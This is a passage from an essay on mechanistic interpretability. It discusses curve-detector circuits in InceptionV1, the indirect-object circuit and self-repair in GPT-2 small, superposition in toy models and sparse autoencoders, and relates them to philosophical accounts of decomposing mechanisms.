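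Radford and colleagues' abstract describes "a single unit which performs sentiment analysis", but their account of the text-generation experiment says only that the unit has a direct influence on the text. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) repeats the finding in stronger terms, describing the single unit as "responsible for the decision about sentiment".

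This weakens the retracing reading, which assumes that researchers began by assigning whole abilities to single parts. The sentiment neuron fits this assumption fairly well if judging sentiment counts as a whole ability, but the object detectors fit it badly. The network's ability was recognizing scenes, and Zhou and colleagues had already divided it among units for beds, lamps and paintings, which is closer to complex localization. They lacked the other half of such an explanation, an account of how the network builds a bed unit from earlier units and how it gets from beds and lamps to "bedroom".

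## Circuits built from neurons and attention heads

How a network builds and uses its detectors depends on the weights between neurons. A group at OpenAI set out to interpret these weights, working mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) based the project on three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often single neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, and that people can read meaningful algorithms from the weights. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

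Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known vision networks but had not yet compared the networks systematically.

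The claim about circuits did the most to change what researchers tried to explain. One neuron in the later half of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its weights show that wheel detectors excite it at the bottom of its patch of the image and window detectors excite it at the top. Another circuit recognizes dog heads. Over several layers, it detects left-facing and right-facing heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, and later neurons combine the pathways to respond to either. Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

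Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behavior down into statements about circuits. This assumes near-decomposability, because it works only if each circuit does much the same thing whatever the rest of the network is doing. They also noted that polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to interpret, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. The car feature, for example, becomes hard to follow one layer later, where the network spreads it over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

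### Ten curve detectors

The group studied curve detectors far more closely than any other family of neurons. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten of them in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

Part of the evidence came from feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers also optimized for variety among the images. This showed that curves cause the neurons to fire, but not what else might make them fire weakly.

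Labels based on a neuron's top images leave the same gap. To close it, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one neuron, without seeing its activations. The photographs ranged from those that strongly inhibited the neuron to those that strongly activated it. The strongest activations reliably came from curves but were rare. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each case by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest were faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

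The group also drew their own curves so that they could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. As a curve rotated, one neuron's activation fell while the next one's rose. The family's coverage had two sizable gaps, partly filled by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. The detectors were also fragile, since changes too small for a person to notice could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

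### Reading the weights and rebuilding them

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler detectors for smaller or rougher curves. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each full curve detector, with one weight for each position in the patch. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, and the later neuron adds up evidence for a piece of curve at each point along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places.

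Suppose three early detectors at different points along the arc each have an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and a detector for the opposite orientation has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.8. The total is 3 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the curve neuron fires unless its constant is too negative. If only the opposing detector is active, the total is negative and the output is zero.

The same kind of explanation applies back to the first layers, where edge filters combine into short lines, which combine into longer lines and early curves. The whole circuit has around 50,000 weights, but the ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them, so a researcher who understands one understands most of the others.

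In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested their account by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand to carry out the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The work involved hundreds of neurons over five layers. When they showed both networks drawn curves, the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade network did not handle color and texture as well.

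This is a demanding test, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would have produced neurons that detect something else. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the trained neurons may do more. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the many smaller weights feeding the curve detectors were for.

The account traces curve detectors back through earlier curve detectors to lines and edges, which are not curves. It therefore avoids an objection that a reader of Bechtel might raise, that explaining a curve detector only by earlier curve detectors is like explaining fermentation by smaller fermentations. A more serious limit is that detecting curves is only one sub-task of classifying photographs, which the network was trained to do. The circuit explains thoroughly how the network detects curves, but much less about how it gets from curves to "clock"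 or "dog".

### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to follow a whole task from input to output in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes this task as one of the earliest and best-known examples of circuit analysis.

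A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

A person could do the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out similar steps, working backward from the output with a method they called path patching:

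1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and record what each head contributes.
2. Choose one head and one destination, such as the model's output or a later head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace what the chosen head sends directly to that destination with its contribution from the other sentence.
4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

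After finding the heads with a large effect on the output, Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that influenced them. The resulting circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record on "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
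| Induction heads | 4 | Provide the same position by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for some of these jobs includes more than the heads' effect on the output. For instance, Wang and colleagues calculated from a name mover's weights what it would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the duplicate token and induction heads less thoroughly.

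The S-inhibition heads (the "S" stands for subject, here John) turned out to pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues altered the signals separately and found that their effects came close to adding up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here *position* is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it points to the other name. The value of *name* is 1 when the name signal is right, 0 when it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 when it is reversed. The formula gives 3.30 when both signals are right, and the measured value was 3.55. It gives −3.30 when both are reversed, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model chose "John" almost as firmly as it had chosen "Mary". The formula fits all six combinations of signals fairly well with only two coefficients, as with Lewontin's independent genes.

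The analysis by Wang and colleagues closely fits Bechtel and Richardson's description of complex localization. It divides an ability into sub-tasks, assigns each one to different components, and describes a mostly simple sequence in which each group of components uses the output of earlier groups. Detecting a repetition, steering attention and copying a name are also different in kind from completing a sentence, and Bechtel thought the operations inside a mechanism usually differ in this way from what the whole mechanism does.

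The parts also changed, from neurons to attention heads, but this gives the new-parts reading little support. Wang and colleagues left the neurons running and mostly did not study them, so they did not turn to heads after failing to match neurons with sub-tasks. Removing any one layer of neurons except the first did little harm, but removing every layer of neurons after the first destroyed the ability. The neurons therefore contribute something that the circuit does not explain.

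### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They then applied three tests. Below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference.

A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

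*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either would pass the first test alone, although it is only half of the explanation. The omission shows up when researchers remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. If K is the circuit they found, nothing remains of it, but the model carries on with the other one. For every K, therefore, the following should be small:

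|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads can form about 67 million possible sets. Wang and colleagues found small differences when they removed random sets or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made its contribution visible. Every head then contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, a small share but enough to count as needed.

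So the circuit passed the easier tests but failed the hardest one. Its faithfulness score is also weak evidence on its own, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, differing by only 0.1.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

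### Heads that take over

The name movers write the answer, but removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search with those heads removed, they found that other heads were now writing the name. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers.

Before the damage, four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John". The damage also made the negative name movers work less strongly against the correct name, and one of them began to favor it.

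Some heads contributed little to the answer, or worked against it, until other heads were removed. This goes beyond ordinary redundancy, in which two parts do the same job all the time. Each such head's contribution to the task depends on the state of the name movers. This was an early sign that a circuit's parts could not be fully described one at a time.

It also creates a problem for ablation. As Gregory's radio example shows, researchers can misjudge what a part does from the deficit that removing it causes. They can also be misled when removing a part causes no deficit. Someone who had only removed the three name mover heads and looked at the final answer would have concluded that they hardly mattered, although they are mainly responsible for writing the name in the intact model. Some of the weak effects that Morcos and colleagues found when they removed selective neurons might have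 a similar cause, but their experiment could not show this.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. They did not test this, and did not know whether the model compensated similarly in other tasks.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. Later parts of the models often compensated for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it overshot. It came partly from the model's final rescaling step, which adjusts all contributions together, and partly from small sets of neurons.

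Self-repair does not by itself make a model an integrated system. When the name movers are removed, a backup head's weights stay the same and only its input changes, so it can still be described as a separate part with its own job, like a hospital's emergency generator. That description fits less well when the repair is spread over many parts that also do other things, and Rushing and Nanda's results look more like this than like a few dedicated backups.

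Some heads also have more than one job in the intact model. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns, raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, their output mainly provides the S-inhibition heads with the position of a name. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) reports a head that does different things in different parts of the same prompt. The circuit predicts argument names in code documentation and recovers at most half of the model's performance. For Ylikoski, a shared part must perform the same sub-task each time. The induction heads may meet this condition if their sub-task is simply to find an earlier match, but it is harder to see how the docstring head could.

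### New sentences

Wang and colleagues found their circuit using sentences from a small set of templates, and several studies from 2026 examine how far such circuits generalize. One common test case is subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) reports that an agreement circuit worked in other templates, in natural sentences and with 36 new pairs of verb forms, but failed when an adverb came before the verb.

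*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is less encouraging. In GPT-2 small, different templates for the agreement task produced circuits with little overlap, which the paper interprets as the model using different circuits for them. But little overlap does not always mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found with words of one frequency still worked well with words of another, with transfer scores of 0.81 to 0.99. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the study also trained models to answer either by copying from the prompt or from memory, depending on the first token. Circuits transferred less well between these two routes, and their overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits within the same route.

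These studies may both be right, because one changed sentence structure and the other changed word frequency. A circuit may still work when the vocabulary changes but not when the sentence structure does.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found such a difference within the original name task. They traced a separate circuit for each sentence by identifying the signals that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right name came before or after the wrong one in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they clustered by wording instead.

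One of the three name movers, head 9 in layer 9, appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as something like the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about the structure of the sentence. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the signals differ however they are described. Franco and colleagues therefore support Wang and colleagues' account of what the head does, but show that the earlier steps vary.

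### Old mistakes

A circuit can also reproduce a model's right answers without explaining its wrong ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the 26-head circuit on sentences where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. With the other heads set to their averages, the circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. When the circuit didn't match the model's error, it usually gave the right answer. The model errs on under 1% of sentences in this task, so the problem barely affects an average over all sentences.

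One possible explanation is that the model makes its errors by small margins, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. The gap shrank for some other tasks and models, but it remained for the name task in every circuit they tested.

They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 contributions from heads at particular positions in the sentence raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on new data, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

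Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions recovered 137 errors. In 120 of these cases, they could make the original circuit choose the wrong name by changing only the signal from its S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Much of that change came from the object in the sentence, which has no role in Wang and colleagues' account. When the researchers changed the object information that the added heads carried, for example from "bone" to "snack", the circuit chose the right name again in 107 of the 137 cases. The name movers were still copying names and the S-inhibition heads were still steering them, but which name they copied could depend on the object John was giving away.

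## Superposition of features in shared neurons

Cammarata and colleagues could interpret the curve circuit because each neuron in it responds mainly to one thing, but many neurons in the same network respond to several. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether these share some subtle property. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious property in common.

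Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated features. A better description will not give this neuron a single function. The neuron also fails Ylikoski's condition for shared parts, since detecting whiskers and detecting car fronts are different sub-tasks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility of such neurons back to work by Hinton in 1981. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls dividing a network into neurons, attention heads or layers "the naive approach".

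InceptionV1 has a car detector whose signal spreads into dog neurons one layer later. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so trouble telling them apart didn't explain the mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues thought that the mixing saved neurons, and they called the arrangement superposition. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

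### Features as directions

Superposition makes sense only if a feature can be something other than a neuron. The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature is a direction in activation space and that a layer's activations are a sum of such directions:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here x₁ is how strongly the first feature is present and w₁ is its direction. A neuron that responds only to lamps is a special case where the lamp direction lies along that neuron's axis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

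Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the experimental support for this hypothesis as overwhelming. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, are more careful, noting that superposition requires only some features to be directions and that researchers have found counterexamples to the claim that all of them are.

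A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a layer reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called *interference*.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows in advance what features a real network represents, so Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into m and then tries to rebuild them:

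h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. The same matrix with rows and columns swapped, Wᵀ, reads the features back. The numbers in b are adjustable constants, or biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared errors, with each feature weighted by an importance I that the researchers chose:

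L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them, at first by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions. When they were very rare, even the most important features shared dimensions. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, however rare they were.

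The ReLU allows two features to share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If h = x₁ − x₂, the network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), with errors only when both are active. Shi and colleagues calculate the average squared error for features that are either on or off, each with probability p. Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p, while storing both gives 2p². If each feature is on 5% of the time, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Storing both is worse if each is on more than half the time.

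A feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is not represented, depending on how rare and important it is, and the changes between these outcomes are sharp. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found the same three outcomes in a related model with a different activation function, so they are less likely to depend on the exact setup.

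This first model has no real neurons, because nothing distinguishes the axes of h from other directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but every neuron was polysemantic when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, both kinds of neuron occurred in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Labeling a neuron by the images that activate it most would miss the features with small weights.

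### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The features' directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, each 72 degrees from the next.

The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. It is about 0.31 for neighbors in the pentagon and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. The table shows the readings for all five features when some of them are active with a value of 1. The last column shows the readings after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

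| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings and the bias removes the two small positive ones. Feature 1 remains, but its reading is 0.69 instead of 1. Making all five directions about a fifth longer and adjusting the bias to match restores the reading to 1. The trained networks similarly learned a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

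The last row shows how the scheme fails. Features 1 and 3 are both present, but they point in mostly opposite directions and nearly cancel. Their sum points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them, and raises its reading to 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the network's output shows feature 2, which is absent, and leaves out features 1 and 3.

Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. With each feature active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain more than one, so the failures have little effect. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain at least two, and the pentagon would fail too often to be useful.

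The second row shows that neighboring features do not interfere with each other, and the trained network's arrangement seems to reflect this. Elhage and colleagues found that the network placed features that always occurred together at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. It placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

### Inseparable parts or the wrong axes

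One interpretation of these results is that superposition defeats localization. Each feature involves many neurons, each of which serves many features. Even the directions that represent features interfere with one another, so the network's readout of one feature depends on which others are active. Bechtel and Richardson might well call such a system minimally decomposable.

The other possibility is that researchers were looking along the wrong axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating" much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that the architecture fixes the neuron axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. On this view, assigning functions to individual neurons was a false localization, and the network may be nearly decomposable once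 someone finds the right directions. Elhage and colleagues consider it most important that each feature's meaning doesn't depend on the values of the others, because otherwise nobody could understand a large network piece by piece. Lewontin's independent genes matter to biologists for the same reason.

The pentagon gives some support to both. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension dedicated to a feature by dividing the feature's squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. For each feature in the pentagon, this is 1 / (1 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65), or 0.4. Its squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, more than its squared overlap with itself. If we treat this as the kind of measure Wimsatt proposed, the five directions fall far short of near decomposability. They work as separate parts only because the inputs rarely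 activate two at once and the ReLU removes most of the leakage.

Near-decomposability then depends on the network's usual inputs as well as the network itself, and unusual inputs can destroy it. Elhage and colleagues saw a version of this in toy networks. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to do as much damage as possible.

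The toy model cannot show which view is right for real networks, because its features are separate from the outset. The researchers generated the features, and the training objective adds up the error on each one. They describe the input x as the activations of an "idealized, disentangled larger model". The experiment shows that neurons can look thoroughly mixed even when separate features exist, but it gives no reason to think that a language model, trained to predict text, has separate features to find.

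The definition of a feature in "Toy Models of Superposition" has the same difficulty. The paper mostly uses "feature" to mean a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and it acknowledges that this is slightly circular. The definition also builds in something like the new-parts reading, since it assumes that features could be localized in neurons if the network were big enough.

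Features that occur together are even harder to tell apart. When two toy features were always active together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum. Someone studying that network would reasonably count one feature, although the researchers had put in two. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text, where many words go together. According to Shi and colleagues, the overlap between related features in these networks can help to reconstruct them. The directions also formed clusters and circles like some that researchers had seen in language models and that the standard account did not explain. If real features behave like this, some of what the toy model treats as interference carries information about how features are related, and filtering it all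 out would be a mistake.

### Other sources of mixed neurons

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the simplest. If a layer has as many neurons as features but the features' directions don't line up with the neuron axes, every neuron responds to a mixture of features. Bau and colleagues deliberately created this misalignment with a random rotation, which could not increase the overlap between the features' directions.

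Mixed neurons can also form by accident. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports mathematical work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with more neurons than features, where each feature could have its own neuron. Training starts with random weights, and some features happen to start out strongest on the same neuron. Pressure to keep activations sparse, or noise in training, can then keep them there.

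Some apparent mixing of features may come from the way researchers measure it. A neuron that responds to the written word "bank" in any of its meanings represents a single feature, but standard scores can flag it as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested nine language models with words that have several meanings. Among the neurons that standard scores had flagged, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron shared a word form.

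*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found an overlap of more than 60% between the GPT-2 neurons most active for positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset and those most active for negative ones. The paper interprets this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But both classes are film reviews, so a neuron that responds to any mention of films would count as polysemantic by this test.

Shi and colleagues therefore require more evidence of superposition than mixed neurons. They define features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single method can still read each of them back accurately. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, researchers would have to read back more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model.

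### Storing features and computing with them

The first toy model only stores features and returns them. A network must also compute new ones, such as "dog head" from "snout" and "ear", which is harder to do with shared neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with features that share neurons, using the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3. Two neurons can compute this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their network had 40 neurons, enough for separate circuits for 20 features, but they gave it 100 features. Each neuron served only one feature when the features were common, but every neuron served several when they were rare enough, and the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

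In a smaller network, they traced how two of the neurons did this. The first neuron receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½. Its activation feeds A's output with a weight of ½ and B's output with a weight of 2. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so it adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, and 4 to B's output, which should be zero. The second neuron strongly inhibits B's output in just this case, making the total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

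Someone who studied the second neuron alone could find out that it suppresses B's output when A is positive, but not that this undoes a side effect of the first neuron. Bechtel and Richardson had this kind of mutual correction in mind when they described integrated systems. A supporter of direct localization could answer that the network still does one simple thing to each feature.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. The number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n, but they can compute at most about n²/log n. Doubling the neurons would roughly square the number of features a layer can store, but at best about quadruple the number it can compute. Shi and colleagues add that the limit applies to a design that must handle any task in a large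 family, so a network specialized for one task might need fewer neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) design a layer of shared neurons that computes AND for every pair in a long list of features. The AND of two features is true when both are present. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a particular pair shows whether that pair is present. No neuron is dedicated to that pair, and removing any one neuron would change the average little. If trained networks work like this, it would help explain why ablating a single neuron often has little effect.

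Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether training produces such designs. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the setup had mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

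Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others instead of sharing neurons for computation, even though the same error makes a toy network share space for storage. When they penalized large errors more heavily, by using the fourth power, the network did share its neurons. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They checked this by copying one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons that served another feature. In every pair they tested, the network produced the second feature's output.

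### Evidence from large models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact". Some evidence points toward superposition. In a 2023 study of the Pythia language models, discussed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to multiple unrelated two-word phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated one phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. This is what one would expect if the phrase had a direction shared among neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

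Further evidence for superposition comes from how error falls as models get wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that if a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, its error should fall in proportion to one over its width, because the average squared overlap between feature directions falls at that rate. In open language models, error fell as width to the power of −0.91, reasonably close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison counts each word or word piece in the vocabulary as a feature and measures overlaps only in the model's final step. It does not examine the intermediate layers, and something other than interference between features could produce a similar exponent.

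Neurons have turned out to be more useful for interpreting models than their reputation suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that descriptions in terms of neurons were just as sparse as descriptions in terms of the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, the main tool for undoing superposition. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control subject-verb agreement. In a task that required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

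This is consistent with superposition, since each of those hundred neurons may do unrelated things in other sentences. But researchers can infer little about whether small groups of neurons can serve as parts from the strong case against single neurons having single jobs.

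## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Elhage and colleagues knew which features their toy networks stored because they had defined the features themselves. In a real model, researchers have only the activations, and must infer from them both the feature directions and how strongly each feature is present. Many different sets of directions can add up to the same activations, so the problem has no single answer without further constraints. Researchers usually assume that only a few features are present at a time and look for directions that fit this assumption.

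A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained model. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers usually call these entries features, though it takes further tests to show that they match anything the model itself represents.

The work on sparse autoencoders fits the new-parts reading better than any other episode in interpretability. Researchers had failed to find a single function for most neurons, so they studied dictionary entries instead of neurons and looked for a single function for each entry.

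### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activations of one layer at one position in a text. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant, b_dec, from x, computes one weighted sum for each dictionary entry, adds another constant and uses a ReLU to replace negative values with zero. This gives f, a list with one activation for each entry. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each activation by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the products to get x̂, an approximation of x. The encoder's constants and ReLU filter out small false readings, as the bias and ReLU did in the pentagon.

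Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error, which keeps the approximation close to the real activations. Without it, the SAE could set every entry to zero. The second term is a penalty proportional to the total activation of the entries, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more entries than neurons could reproduce the activations perfectly by using most of its entries at once, and these would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at one, or multiply the penalty by the length. Otherwise the SAE could make the penalty very small by using tiny activations and very long directions.

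The sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate the strength of features, an error that researchers call shrinkage. Suppose the activations consist of a single feature with a strength of 1. Training then minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the SAE's estimate of that strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

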